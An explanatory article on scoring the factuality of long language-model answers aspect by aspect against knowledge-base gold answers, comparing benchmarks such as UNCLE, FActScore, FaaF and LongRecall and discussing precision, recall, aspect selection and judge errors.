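# Scoring the factuality of long answers aspect by aspect against a knowledge base

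## What does it mean to grade a long answer aspect by aspect?

Aspect-by-aspect grading measures how much of a long answer from a language model is correct. It suits answers about an entity, meaning a person, film, company, disease or anything else that could have its own encyclopedia entry. Before the model writes, the evaluators fix a list of properties, called aspects, that the answer should cover, such as a person's date of birth or a disease's symptoms. Each aspect has a gold answer, a stored value that the evaluators treat as correct. A grader then looks for each aspect in the model's answer, compares what it finds with the gold answer and records a verdict. A formula turns the verdicts into a score.

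Researchers use this method, among others, to study hallucination, in which a language model writes fluent statements that are false or that no source supports. These statements usually appear among true ones, often in the same sentence, and a reader without the facts at hand cannot tell them apart.

### Why one label fits a paragraph badly

One label is enough to grade a reply to a question with one short answer. For example, the grading prompt in *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization* (2026) includes a case whose gold answer is the names of Barack Obama's daughters, Malia and Sasha. A reply is correct if it contains the important information and contradicts none of it, incorrect if any statement in it contradicts the gold answer, and not attempted if it leaves the information out without contradicting anything. These labels cover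 nearly every possible reply because the question asks for one thing.

A paragraph about a film can fit all three descriptions at once if it gets the language right, gets the running time wrong and omits the awards. A grader who has to choose a single label needs a policy for such mixtures, and every policy has a drawback. If one error makes the whole answer incorrect, longer answers fail more often even when their statements are equally reliable. For example, if each statement independently has a 95% chance of being right, an answer with five statements has about a 77% chance of being free of error, while an answer with twenty has about a 36% chance. If an answer passes when most of it is true, a flawless paragraph gets the same label as one that contains a serious falsehood.

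Grading sentence by sentence is of limited help because a single sentence can mix supported and unsupported facts. *FActScore* (2023), a widely used factuality metric, reports that 40% of ChatGPT's sentences did so.

The choice of unit can change which model comes out ahead. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it published two error rates for each of several models in a chart titled *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*. The models o3 and GPT-4o were practically level by claim, with 12.7% of o3's claims incorrect against 12.9% of GPT-4o's. But o3 did worse by response, with at least one major incorrect claim in 22.0% of its answers against 20.6% of GPT-4o's. Length may explain part of this, since o3 also made more correct claims per response (7.7 against 6.8) and a fuller answer has more places for an error. The unit is not the only difference between the two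 rates, because the second also leaves out minor errors.

A finer scale does not remove the difficulty. The grader in these evaluations is often an LLM judge, a language model that evaluators prompt to grade another model's answer, and it can return a mark out of ten as easily as a yes or no. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of grading criteria, objects that a single number gives no reasons and is little use for diagnosis. *Prosa* (2026), a benchmark built on user chats in Brazilian Portuguese, adds that giving one overall score requires a strong judge, because the judge has to combine many considerations reliably. Both works are about the quality of answers in general, but the point also applies to factual accuracy. If a paragraph on a film gets six out of ten, the mark does not show whether the model got the running time or the producers wrong.

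### Triples, gold answers and an example

Checking the parts of an answer separately requires something to check them against, such as a knowledge base, which is a structured store of facts. Wikidata, a free knowledge base that volunteers edit, stores each fact as a triple of subject, property and value, such as (*V for Vendetta*, original language, English). Triples suit aspect-by-aspect grading because the subject is the entity, the property can serve as an aspect, and the value is the gold answer. A property may have several values, as when a film has more than one producer.

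*UNCLE* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark of this kind, with more than 1,000 entities in five domains. For the film *V for Vendetta*, the prompt is to write a one-paragraph introduction that includes six named aspects.

| Aspect | Gold answer |
|---|---|
| Duration | 132 minutes |
| Original language | English |
| Production designer | Owen Paterson |
| Producer | Joel Silver, Grant Hill, Lilly Wachowski, Lana Wachowski |
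| Distribution format | video on demand |
| Award received | Saturn Award for Best Actress |

The following answer to that prompt is invented, and no model wrote it:

> V for Vendetta is a 133-minute English-language film. Owen Paterson designed the production. Joel Silver and the Wachowskis produced it. I am not sure what awards it received. James Cameron directed it.

A grader has several things to judge in this short answer. The running time is off by one minute. "The Wachowskis" covers two of the four producers, and Grant Hill is missing. The answer expresses doubt about the awards and omits the distribution format. It ends by naming a director, which the prompt did not request, and the name is wrong (James McTeigue directed the film).

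A gold answer is a stored value, and it can be wrong. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), which uses obscure facts to estimate the size of language models, reports an audit of 557 questions drawn from Wikidata that found several kinds of error. Wikidata gave 2015 as the founding year of Makran Medical College, where Wikipedia gives 2017, and it still placed the headquarters of the streaming company Roku in Los Gatos after a move to San Jose in 2019. Other values were politically disputed, as with Cape Plaka in Crimea. After the auditors corrected five gold answers, models that had been marked wrong turned out to have been right. Stored values can also be incomplete, which is a milder problem. The entry for *V for Vendetta* lists one award and one distribution format, so a true statement about another award would not match it.

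### The whole response, the atomic claim and the preset aspect

Whole-response grading gives the entire answer one judgment. A judge reads the invented paragraph, perhaps with the six gold answers beside it, and returns a label or a score. This is simple and requires no list of aspects, but it leaves the judge to decide privately how much a wrong director matters compared with a missing producer.

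In claim-based grading, a grader extracts atomic claims from the answer after the model has written it, then checks them one at a time. In the definition *OpenFActScore* (2025) uses, an atomic claim is a short statement with a single piece of information, and one sentence may contain several. The first sentence of the invented answer has at least two, the running time and the language. Zhang (2026), in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, calls this extraction candidate-side decomposition, where the candidate is the answer being graded. The grader checks the claim that James Cameron directed the film and finds it false, but it doesn't check the distribution format because the answer contains no claim about it.

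With preset aspects, the list exists before the answer does. Zhang uses the term reference-side decomposition for splitting the reference into facts and checking whether the answer gives each one. Grading by preset aspects is a form of this, and a knowledge base makes the splitting unnecessary because its facts are already separate. The grader can now see that the answer omits the distribution format, because nothing in the answer matches that item on the list. But the false claim about the director falls outside the list, so a grader who follows the list strictly has no place to record it.

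Some preset lists don't come from a knowledge base. In *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (2025), a long answer must combine five pieces of information, each of which also has its own short question and answer. The judge receives the long answer and the five gold answers, looks for the passage that addresses each one, and returns five scores of 0 or 1.

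The difference between the two kinds of list corresponds to an older distinction in the study of search and classification, between precision and recall. Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, define both for long answers:

- factual precision = claims in the answer that the evidence supports ÷ all claims in the answer
- factual recall = reference facts that the answer covers ÷ all reference facts

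If an answer makes four claims, all of them supported, and covers four of the ten facts in the reference, its precision is 100% and its recall is 40%. A judge labels each claim as supported, contradicted or not supported, and only supported claims count towards precision. A true statement therefore lowers precision as much as a false one if the retrieved evidence neither supports nor contradicts it.

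Candidate-side decomposition naturally measures precision. But as Zhang points out, nothing in the procedure lists what the answer leaves out, so a judge can verify every claim in an incomplete answer and pass it. *FActScore* acknowledges that its own metric may give a higher score to a model that often declines to answer or writes fewer facts. Reference-side decomposition lists what the answer should contain, which makes it possible to measure recall. The score then also depends on any arbitrary choices in the reference. When the aspects are preset, the people who choose them decide what counts as a complete answer.

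### Why the question names the aspects

Yang and colleagues name the aspects in the question so that different models' scores can be compared. An evaluator could instead keep the list of aspects private, ask an open question about the film and count how many aspects the answer covered. But one model might then write about the plot and the cast, and another about the budget and the reception. Some of these facts are much easier to get right than others, so the scores would not measure the same thing. When the question names the aspects, every model is asked to write about the same things and is graded against the same gold answers.

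The problem also arises when some models are more cautious than others. A cautious model can raise its precision by giving only the year of release and the language, which almost any model gets right, while a more informative model tries to name the production designer and is sometimes wrong. One remedy is to require a certain number of facts. Jafari and colleagues describe an earlier method that set this number at the median count of claims from a collection of models. They object that the target then depends on the models being evaluated. Adding a few models that make many claims raises the target and lowers the recall of all the others. Grading by aspect avoids this because *V for Vendetta* has the same six aspects whichever models are evaluated.

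Their own solution is to retrieve documents for each question and extract the reference facts from those, on average about eleven for a biography. Recall is then measured against a source outside the models, but the request is still open and doesn't specify which facts the evaluators will look for. Naming the aspects in the request removes this ambiguity and changes how an omission should be judged. A model asked only to introduce a film may sensibly leave out the distribution format, since few readers care about it, but if the request mentioned the format, leaving it out means the model has failed to do part of what the user wanted.

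Another benefit is that each aspect can also be asked about in its own question. An evaluator can ask for the paragraph and then separately for the running time, the producer and so on, using the same gold answers for both. Yang and colleagues describe their dataset as the first to link long and short questions directly in this way. They wanted the link because they were studying whether models admit uncertainty where they lack knowledge. An admission like the one about awards in the invented answer is easier to interpret if the evaluator also knows how the model replies when asked only about awards.

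Naming the aspects makes the task somewhat less realistic. People ask chatbots for an introduction to a film, but they seldom ask for it to cover the production designer and the distribution format. A score on named aspects measures how well a model fills in a requested list in prose, which is related to, but different from, how reliable the model is when it chooses what to include.

### Earlier forms of the idea

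Researchers were comparing facts in relation form before today's chatbots existed. In *Assessing The Factual Accuracy of Generated Text*, Goodrich, Rao and colleagues (2019) wanted to evaluate a model that wrote the opening sections of Wikipedia articles. The usual metric for such work, ROUGE, counts the words that a generated text shares with a reference text, so the errors that matter most barely lower the score. In their example, the reference gives Brad Pitt's year of birth as 1963, and the generated sentence is identical except that it gives 1961. Five of the six words match, so the simplest version of ROUGE gives 0.83, even though the only fact in the sentence is wrong.

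They therefore represented each fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, and trained a model to extract such triples from text. The calculation has three steps:

1. Extract the triples from the reference text and from the generated text.
2. Keep only those generated triples whose subject and relation also occur together in the reference, since the reference can neither confirm nor refute the rest.
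3. Divide the number of kept triples whose object agrees as well by the number of kept triples.

For the Brad Pitt sentence, the subject and relation match the reference but the object does not, so the score is 0. This score is a form of precision. It does not fall when a generated text omits most of the reference or adds false statements about things the reference does not mention. The facts for comparison came from the reference text. Wikidata supplied only the extractor's training examples and, with them, the fixed set of relations.

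To test the metric, Goodrich and colleagues swapped dates, places and people in opening sections from Wikipedia. ROUGE still gave the altered texts 97 out of 100. The metric, using their main extraction model, gave 65, well above the roughly 31 they expected from the number of facts altered. The best version of the metric correlated with human scores slightly better than the best version of ROUGE did, at 0.668 against 0.639 on summaries about actors and 0.453 against 0.435 on a random selection of topics. But each comparison used 30 texts, too few to separate numbers so close together. Extraction remains the weak point of the approach. *A review of faithfulness metrics for hallucination assessment in Large Language Models* (2025) still lists the comparison of fact triples among current techniques, but warns that extractors can miss complex statements and do poorly with implicit ones.

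*Grounded Keys-to-Text Generation* (Brahman, Peng and colleagues, 2022) came closer to the present method by moving the list of properties into the model's input. The models received an entity's name and a set of keys without values, for instance Barack Obama with birth date, birthplace, parents, spouse and children. They also received web passages to search for the values. The keys came from Wikidata and from Wikipedia's infoboxes, the panels of basic facts beside an article, so the researchers had the correct values for grading.

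Their metric, MAFE (Multi-Aspect Factuality Evaluation), uses questions and answers to measure recall and precision. For recall, one model turns each stored triple into a question, and a second model tries to answer it from the generated text. A third model then compares that answer with the stored value by meaning rather than wording, so "wrestler" can match "professional wrestling". For precision, the questions come from the generated text and the answers from the stored facts.

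On 297 generated paragraphs, MAFE's correlation with human judgments of factuality was 60.14 on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement. BERTScore, which compares texts by the similarity of their words in context, reached 56.76, and ROUGE reached 56.75. This modest lead cannot be credited to the keys alone, because MAFE also asks questions about a reference paragraph from Wikipedia, and the reported figure combines all the questions, for both precision and recall. The experiment therefore supports question-based checking in general more than it supports a fixed list of properties. Yang and colleagues also give their models an entity and a list of properties without values, but they use neither the web passages nor the reference paragraph. The model has to supply the values from what it learned in training, and the grader can compare them only with the gold answers.

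## Where do the aspects and their gold answers come from?

Yang and colleagues took UNCLE's entities, aspects and gold answers from Wikidata, but they had to decide which entities to include and which of each entity's many properties an answer should cover. Other benchmarks get their reference facts from encyclopedia articles, web searches, or answers written by people or language models.

### Building UNCLE from Wikidata

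Yang and colleagues first sampled entities in five domains. They wanted some entities with plenty of information online and others with little, since a model is more likely to know about the former. To measure this, they used the number of properties Wikidata lists for each entity. They took the measure from *Multi-group Uncertainty Quantification for Long-form Text Generation* (Liu and Wu, 2024), which sorted people into four groups by property count, from fewer than 25 to 100 or more.

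The count is easy to obtain, but it measures how much Wikidata's editors have entered, which may differ from how much people have written about the entity elsewhere. *Head-to-Tail* (2023), an earlier test of what language models know, also counted triples for entities from the knowledge base DBpedia, but for some other sources it used audience figures, such as votes for films on IMDb and ratings of books on Goodreads. *KGHaluBench* (Robertson, Liang and colleagues, 2026) combines Wikipedia page views with the number of stored statements, article length and four other statistics. It learns a weight for each because some predict a model's accuracy better than others. It also discards any entity with fewer than three usable properties, so it leaves out the most obscure entities before it tests any model.

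To choose the aspects for each domain, Yang and colleagues listed every property of the sampled entities, counted how many entities had each one, and kept the most frequent. For example, they would keep duration but not filming location if nearly all the films had the first and only a few had the second. They then went through the top-ranked properties by hand and removed those that did not suit a short question, were too hard to answer or mattered little, such as the Freebase ID and the IMDb ID, which identify an entity in other databases. *Doctoral Advisor or Medical Condition* (Razniewski, Baralaman and Nutt, 2017) reports that such codes typically make up 10% to 40% of a person's properties in Wikidata, so counting alone would not have excluded them.

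Finally, GPT-4o wrote the questions, and the authors reviewed all of them. One long-form question asks for an introduction to Jackie Chan, including his birthdate, place of birth, citizenship and language. Each of these aspects also has a short-form question, such as "What is Jackie Chan's birthdate?" An entity can have several long-form questions that cover different aspects, so the benchmark has nearly four times as many long-form questions as entities.

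| Domain | Entities | Long-form questions |
|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 319 | 1,275 |
| Companies | 264 | 896 |
| Films | 236 | 754 |
| Astronomical objects | 171 | 642 |
| Diseases | 76 | 365 |
| Total | 1,066 | 3,932 |

There are also more than 20,000 pairs of short-form questions and gold answers, about five for each long-form question. The domains differ in size, so a score pooled over all the long-form questions gives a model's knowledge of people about three and a half times the weight of its knowledge of diseases.

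### Is a frequent property an important one?

Selecting properties by frequency is practical because a frequent property has a stored value for most entities in the domain, so the same aspects can be used for many of them. Yang and colleagues defend the method partly on these practical grounds, arguing that it excludes rare properties that would add noise. But they also describe the selected properties as the most important and relevant, which cannot be established from frequency counts.

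"Distribution format" illustrates the gap. The property was common enough among films to pass the count, and it also passed the review by hand. Yet its value for *V for Vendetta*, "video on demand", gives a reader almost no information about the film, since the same is true of most commercial films. The six aspects in the question leave out the director, the cast and the year of release, although the benchmark's question about *The Matrix* does ask for the director. In the *V for Vendetta* question, the distribution format counts as much as the producer. One of Yang and colleagues' complaints about open questions was that models often express uncertainty about unimportant details. A model that expresses uncertainty about the distribution format is doing the same thing, but here the question asks for that detail.

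A property's frequency in Wikidata can be a misleading guide to its importance, because editors add data for reasons that have little to do with readers' interests. Razniewski and colleagues report that bots created 90% of the data. At the time of their study, about 27,000 people in Wikidata had a blood type and only 2,000 had a hair color, though hair color is generally more interesting. Importance also varies between entities of the same kind, which a single list for all biographies cannot reflect. For example, political party matters more than instruments played for most politicians, but less for most musicians.

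Razniewski and colleagues tested how well frequency agrees with human judgment using 350 records, each with a person and two properties. The properties came from the 101 that Wikidata used for at least 1,000 people, excluding identifiers. For each record, ten crowd workers read a short biography and chose the property that would be more interesting to know about that person. On the 150 records where at least 80% of the workers agreed, the average agreement was 87.5%. Always choosing the more frequent property matched the majority on 60.6% of these records, compared with 50% for random choice. Counting only people with the same occupation did no better, at 58.6%. Wikidata's own tool for suggesting properties to editors reached 61.3%, and its choices were almost identical to those of a simple count.

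In their better methods, they trained classifiers to predict from the words of a person's Wikipedia article which of two properties Wikidata lists for that person. For "position played on team" and "religious order", for instance, the classifier learned to associate "footballer" with the first and "jesuit" with the second. Treating the predicted property as the more interesting one matched the majority on 72% of the records. A vote among five methods (this one, two measures of topic similarity and two simple counts) reached 74%.

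These results do not mean that 40% of UNCLE's aspects are badly chosen. Razniewski and colleagues paired properties at random from a long list, while Yang and colleagues kept only the top of the list and then reviewed it. The older study also covers only people, and it asked what would be interesting, not what an answer should contain. Few readers find a date of birth interesting, but a biography without one looks incomplete. Still, if frequency is only slightly better than chance at predicting which of two properties people care about, selecting for importance depends mostly on the manual review, which did not remove the distribution format.

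### Weighting facts by importance

An alternative to removing minor facts is to count them for less. Jafari and colleagues do this with the reference facts that they extract from retrieved documents. After merging near-duplicates, they have an LLM judge give every fact two ratings from 1 to 5. One is for relevance, meaning how directly the fact helps to answer the question, and the other is for salience, meaning how central it is to the topic. The calculation rescales each rating to run from 0 to 1 and combines them:

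- rescaled rating = (rating − 1) ÷ 4
- importance = α × rescaled relevance + β × rescaled salience
- weighted recall = total importance of the facts the answer covers ÷ total importance of all reference facts

The constants α and β set the balance between the two ratings, and both are 1 for the combined score in their experiments. Suppose a judge gives a film's director 5 for relevance and 5 for salience, and its distribution format 3 and 1. The director then has an importance of 2 and the format 0.5. If these are the only reference facts, an answer that gives just one of them has a recall of 50% without weights. With weights, its recall is 80% if it gives the director and 20% if it gives the format.

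Jafari and colleagues tested six models on 183 biographies and on 200 prompts from each of two other collections, LongFact and LongForm. With all facts counted equally, the best model recall was 10.9% on biographies, 44.4% on LongFact and 8.5% on LongForm. They also ranked the facts by importance and measured recall on the top one, the top five and the full set. Models covered a few highly important facts more reliably than everything relevant.

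They conclude that current models do much better on precision than on recall. The figures only partly support this, since three of the six models had higher recall than precision on LongFact. No model's precision on biographies exceeded 14.1%, and in every collection the largest group of claims was neither supported nor contradicted by the retrieved documents. The low scores probably reflect gaps in these documents as well as mistakes by the models. The reference facts come from the same documents.

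The weights depend on an LLM judge's ratings of importance, which may not be stable. In *The Sum of All Summaries*, Ai, Thronson and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 to pick out the most important clauses in documents from 16 genres. The two models' selections agreed at only 0.464, where 1 means identical. When the models instead received a summary and marked the clauses that contributed to it, agreement rose to 0.716. Selecting clauses from a whole document is harder than rating a short list of facts, so the first figure may understate the reliability of Jafari and colleagues' ratings. But their study does not compare the ratings with human judgments, which would have tested that reliability directly.

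Human ratings have a related weakness, since they can depend on what the rater saw beforehand. Razniewski and colleagues asked crowd workers whether three properties of two football players, including the spouse, were interesting. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average rating was 0.43 among workers who had first seen seven important properties and 0.62 among those who had first seen seven unimportant ones. Jafari and colleagues' judge rates the salience of each fact relative to the others on the list, so a fact's weight may also depend on what else the search found.

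Ai and colleagues avoid direct ratings by scoring each piece of information from 0 to 5, according to how many of five summaries of a document include it. The same method could score aspects. If five people each wrote a short introduction to *V for Vendetta*, most would probably name the director and few, if any, would mention video on demand.

### Reference facts from other sources

Wikidata's facts are free to extract, although some are wrong or out of date. Their main limitation is that they are stored as triples, which can record a value, such as the date a disease was discovered, but are poorly suited to explanations, such as how the disease damages the body.

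Encyclopedia articles contain explanations as well as values. *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* used a language model to write five short questions and one long question from each of 600 Wikipedia articles. The researchers then checked all 3,600 questions and found errors in 77, or about 2%, all of them questions that a reader couldn't understand without the article. Nearly two thirds of the facts are definitions, properties, equations or concepts rather than named entities, so they cover a wider range than a list of common properties would allow. The aspects can also suit the individual topic, but because topics no longer share a list, an evaluator can't use these questions to measure how often a model gets birth dates right across hundreds of people. The language model also selected which five facts to ask about from an article of more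 than 1,000 words, and the researchers' check did not test that selection.

Existing answers are another source. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *VERIFACT*, used them to build FactRBench, a benchmark of 1,096 questions from real users. For 649 of these, four leading models of the time wrote answers, and the researchers split the answers into facts, checked each fact against Google Search results and kept the supported ones. The other 447 questions came from Reddit forums on science, history, engineering and economics, and for these they extracted the facts from popular answers written by people. On average, there are 71 reference facts per response for the first group and 64 for the second, far more than in UNCLE's lists of aspects.

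GPT-4o's recall was 77.1% against the reference facts from models but 16.5% against those from people. Liu and colleagues warn that the first figure may be too high, because GPT-4o was one of the four models that supplied the facts. The ranking supports this warning, since the four highest recall scores on those questions belong to the four model families that supplied the facts. Llama 3.1 405B, for example, came fourth of twelve on those questions but ninth on the Reddit questions.

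This cannot be the whole explanation, because Mistral 123B supplied no facts to either set and its recall still fell from 67.3% to 16.6%. Liu and colleagues attribute the general drop to the greater diversity of human answers. If they are right, recall against a reference set written by models partly measures how closely an answer resembles what other models would write. Omitting a fact that all four models left out cannot lower an answer's score. Human answers include more of those facts, but some may be asides that a good answer could omit.

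Splitting answers into facts also introduces errors that a knowledge base avoids. For example, an answer may say that the price of gold could drop by 20% to 50% if demand for jewelry disappeared, and an extractor may leave out the condition. Liu and colleagues use several language models to find and repair such cases, but in a test that favored difficult responses, 22.5% of their extracted facts still lacked some necessary context. Running the models repeatedly also makes the procedure expensive.

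A reference set can contain many facts and still miss important ones. Dejl, Barry and colleagues (2025), in *Comprehensiveness Metrics for Automatic Evaluation of Factual Recall in Text Generation*, extract reference facts from a collection of texts. They explicitly assume that the collection contains all the key information for the question, perhaps along with irrelevant details. Every reference set in this section relies on the same assumption, which is hard to verify.

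*Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (Chen, Feizollahi and colleagues, 2026) presents GAMUT, a benchmark of 1,813 questions about everyday photographs. For each question, Gemini 3.1 Pro searched the web and drafted a list of what a complete answer should contain, then researched the question again from scratch to find what the draft had missed. A small team of trained annotators revised the lists over two rounds. The work needed specialists because annotators from a general pool could not improve on the model's drafts. The finished lists average about 15 checks per question, sorted by importance, and 94% of the checks cite a passage from the web. The lists also allow for open sets of acceptable answers, which a fixed gold answer handles badly. For example, a check can require at least two dishes from a list of seven.

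Gemini 3.1 Pro also came first in the evaluation, with a score of 58.7%. Chen and colleagues show that Gemini's role as judge does not explain this result, since Claude Opus 4.8 produced the same ranking when it graded the answers. But changing the judge does not test whether Gemini benefited from having drafted the lists. The web sources and human revision should reduce any such advantage but may not remove it.

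### Naming the aspects or keeping them hidden

UNCLE gives the model the list of aspects. FactRBench, GAMUT and Jafari and colleagues give it only the question and use the reference facts only for grading, so the score also depends on how well the model selects what to include.

Robertson and colleagues also name the aspects, but they draw three at random from an entity's usable properties. For example, they ask for a brief overview of Robin Williams that includes his occupation, place of birth and children. Random selection can include properties that a frequency cutoff would exclude, and it prevents developers from preparing a model for a fixed list. It also makes some questions much harder than others, since the artist behind an album is usually better known than the record label. Robertson and colleagues therefore estimate each property's difficulty and adjust for it.

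Naming an aspect gives the model some information. Asking which awards a film received implies that it won at least one, so a model that would otherwise have left awards out may fabricate an answer. But naming an aspect also gives the model a reason to express uncertainty that an open-ended answer would probably omit, such as uncertainty about the film's distribution format.

For some questions, naming the reference facts would give away the answer. Liu and colleagues describe how Llama 3.1 70B answered a question about why English is not the official language of the United States. It replied that the country has no official language at the federal level but did not explain why. Its precision was 100% and its recall 33.7%. The reference facts it missed included concerns about discrimination and the view that an official language would exclude immigrants. Asking the model to mention these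 would have given it the explanation the user wanted. A property name such as "date of birth", by contrast, identifies the information without revealing the value. Named aspects therefore suit questions about an entity's attributes much better than questions that ask for reasons.

The main difficulty with hidden aspects is interpreting an omission. In Chen and colleagues' results, the best model missed 29.2% of the checks and contradicted only 4.1%. The model probably couldn't recall some of the missing facts, but it may have been able to recall others and left them out as unnecessary. *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models* (2025) offers evidence that selection matters separately from recall, because the models in that study summarized texts they were given. In ten-word summaries, they tended to include the focus of a medical study and the condition it treated.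 The study design and statistical significance appeared mainly in summaries of 100 words or more. GPT-4o also conveyed more of the information than Llama 3.1 did in summaries of similar length. So with hidden aspects, two models that can recall the same facts can get different scores, and the requested length can change both scores.

One way to reduce the role of selection is to ask a model for everything it knows about an entity. *Beyond Questions* (2026) reproduces a prompt for this from an earlier project, GPTKB. The prompt instructs the model to return all the facts as triples, perhaps 100 or more for a very popular entity. The resulting list reveals more of what the model knows, but it gives little indication of what the model would include in a paragraph.

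UNCLE's paired questions suggest another approach. An evaluator could ask for an introduction to *V for Vendetta* without naming any aspects, and then ask the short-form question for each aspect the model left out. If the model omits the production designer but names Owen Paterson when asked directly, it did not omit him out of ignorance.

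## How is the statement about each aspect found in free text?

A model's answer is ordinary prose that doesn't label which words are about the running time and which are about the producers, so a grader has to find the statement about each aspect before comparing it with a gold answer. In the invented paragraph about *V for Vendetta*, for example, one sentence covers two aspects, and three others refer to the film only as "it".

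Evaluators can give a judge the whole paragraph and the list of aspects, and have it look for a statement about each aspect. Alternatively, they can first split the paragraph into atomic claims without using the list, then match the claims to aspects or check them separately.

### Reading the paragraph with the list at hand

Yang and colleagues give the judge, GPT-4o, the paragraph along with all its short-form questions and gold answers. For each question, GPT-4o writes a line of analysis, in which it both finds the relevant statement and compares it with the gold answer, and then writes a label. In one worked example in the prompt, the question is which instrument John Estes plays, and the gold answer is guitar. The analysis is that the paragraph has him playing the piano, which contradicts the gold answer. The study's main text describes two steps, in which GPT-4o first collects the answers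 that express uncertainty and then compares the rest, but the published prompt has it produce all the labels at once.

For the invented answer, the judge should write one line for each of the six aspects, recording doubt about the awards and no statement about the distribution format. The judge can tell what the word "it" refers to because it reads the whole paragraph. A person can later check the lines against the text.

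The weakness of this arrangement is that the judge's prompt contains the gold answer, "video on demand", so the judge might mistakenly credit the paragraph with those words.

Katranidis and Barany (2024), in *FaaF*, measured how often judges make this kind of mistake. They used 50 questions about Wikipedia articles, each with three answers by GPT-3.5: one written with access to the article, one without it, and one deliberately incomplete. GPT-4 Turbo turned the answers written with the article into 281 facts, between five and six per question, which is close to the number of aspects in an UNCLE question. Human annotators found that the answers written without the article supported 30.6% of these facts and the incomplete answers supported 8.5%.

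The usual method was to ask a judge about each fact in a separate prompt. FaaF (Facts as a Function) instead uses function calling, a feature that makes a language model fill in a form defined by a program. Each fact is a field in the form, and the judge marks every field "true" or "false" in a single call. One version adds the option "not clear from the given passage", which the program converts to "false". Another version has the judge copy a supporting passage before it decides. The table gives the error rates, in percent, against the human labels.

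| Judge | Method | Answers written without the article | Incomplete answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | One prompt per fact | 24.2 | 44.1 |
| | Form, true or false | 22.4 | 8.5 |
| | Form with "not clear" option | 17.7 | 6.7 |
| | Form with supporting passage | 15.6 | 7.5 |
| Claude 3 Opus | One prompt per fact | 42.3 | 76.3 |
| | Form, true or false | 15.3 | 6.7 |
| | Form with "not clear" option | 14.5 | 4.9 |
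| | Form with supporting passage | 24.1 | 5.0 |

The form did better throughout, but not necessarily because the judge saw all the facts together. Claude's very high error rates with separate prompts came mainly from the program that parsed its replies. The program searched for the words "true" and "false", and Claude often used both, for instance when saying it would determine whether the claim was true or false. The GPT models made real errors, accepting facts that the text did not support. When the answer did contain the facts, every judge had an error rate of 3.5% or less.

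With the form, the judges found it harder to reject a fact when the answer discussed the same subject than when it contained almost nothing relevant. For aspect grading, this suggests that an answer with a vague sentence about a film's awards is more likely to be graded wrongly than one that omits them.

Copying out a passage did not always help, either. One fact defined the human climate niche as the range of climates that had supported human life over the past thousand years. The answer gave a similar definition without the thousand years. Claude 3 Opus rejected the fact when it only had to fill in the form. When it had to quote a passage first, it quoted the similar definition and accepted the fact, although the passage covered only part of it.

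### Matching fact to fact

*LongRecall* (Ardestani, Kamalloo and Rafiei, 2025) also starts from a list of reference facts, but splits the answer before looking for those facts in it. The paper's example is a question about influential European film directors. The reference names Federico Fellini, Jean-Luc Godard and Ingmar Bergman, among others. The answer calls Fellini only "Il Maestro", mentions Godard only as an influence on another director, and discusses a "Bergman Jr." A search for matching names would miss Fellini and wrongly count the other two.

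LongRecall has three stages:

1. It splits the answer into facts that make sense on their own, replacing pronouns with names.
2. For each reference fact, it selects a few facts from the answer that might match.
3. A language model decides whether one of these, or several together, establish the reference fact.

The second and third stages can run twice. The program first selects candidates that share words with the reference fact, which takes little compute, and the model checks them. If none is good enough, the program selects candidates that are similar in meaning, and the model checks those. If none of those is good enough either, the program marks the reference fact as missing from the answer.

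Ardestani and colleagues compared LongRecall with a single long prompt that listed all the reference facts and all the facts from the answer, using Gemini 1.5 Flash for both. On QAMPARI, a benchmark of questions whose answers are lists, only 36% of the matches made with the single prompt were correct, against 78% with LongRecall. The two methods found similar shares of the true matches, 92% and 96%. The single prompt's main problem was therefore false matches. The model often matched a reference fact to itself, since both lists were in the prompt. On ExpertQA, where experts' questions have prose answers, the gap was smaller, with 43% of matches correct for the single prompt and 52% for LongRecall.

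The correct labels in this comparison came from another language model, Llama 3.3 70B. Its agreement with the majority of human annotators was 0.87 on QAMPARI and 0.82 on ExpertQA, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, but this check used only 80 pairs of facts from each, and the annotators were the researchers. The tasks were also harder than UNCLE's, because the tested questions had about eleven reference facts each on QAMPARI and fifteen on ExpertQA, and each QAMPARI fact included a sentence or more of evidence. A judge with six short gold answers has fewer facts to mix up. Still, both this study and FaaF found that a judge given the reference is more likely to credit a text with a fact it lacks than to miss one it contains.

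### Splitting the text first

*FActScore* made the second route popular in 2023. It checks whatever the answer contains, without a list of aspects. A program splits a biography into sentences, and the language model InstructGPT breaks each sentence into short facts. For each fact, the program retrieves passages from Wikipedia and asks a language model whether the fact is true. The score is the share of facts that Wikipedia supports.

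People first did this work by hand to validate the procedure. Three systems wrote biographies of 183 people, annotators corrected InstructGPT's splits of the text into facts, and other annotators labeled each fact as supported, not supported or irrelevant. A biography contained 26 to 41 facts on average and cost $4 to label. Where two annotators labeled the same biography, they agreed on 88% to 96% of the facts, depending on the system. Based on the human labels, InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3% and PerplexityAI, which uses web search, 71.5%.

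For each of the three systems, at least one automatic version came within two points of the human score, but no version did so for all three. One version was within 1.4 points for InstructGPT and 0.4 for ChatGPT, but 9.9 points too low for PerplexityAI. These gaps are also differences between averages, so wrongly accepted facts can cancel out wrongly rejected ones. When used as the judge, ChatGPT assessed individual facts better than a smaller Llama model did, but its overall scores were often further off because most of its mistakes were in the same direction.

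This validation mainly tested how well the program checks facts, because the researchers considered InstructGPT's splits close to human ones. They explicitly assumed that every fact has equal weight, which matters for the splitting. The prompt's instruction to produce "independent facts" implies a second assumption, but facts often depend on each other. The annotators used the label "irrelevant" partly for facts that rested on an earlier, unsupported one. For example, if the invented answer added that its director had also made *Titanic*, this would be true of James Cameron but irrelevant, because he did not direct *V for Vendetta*.

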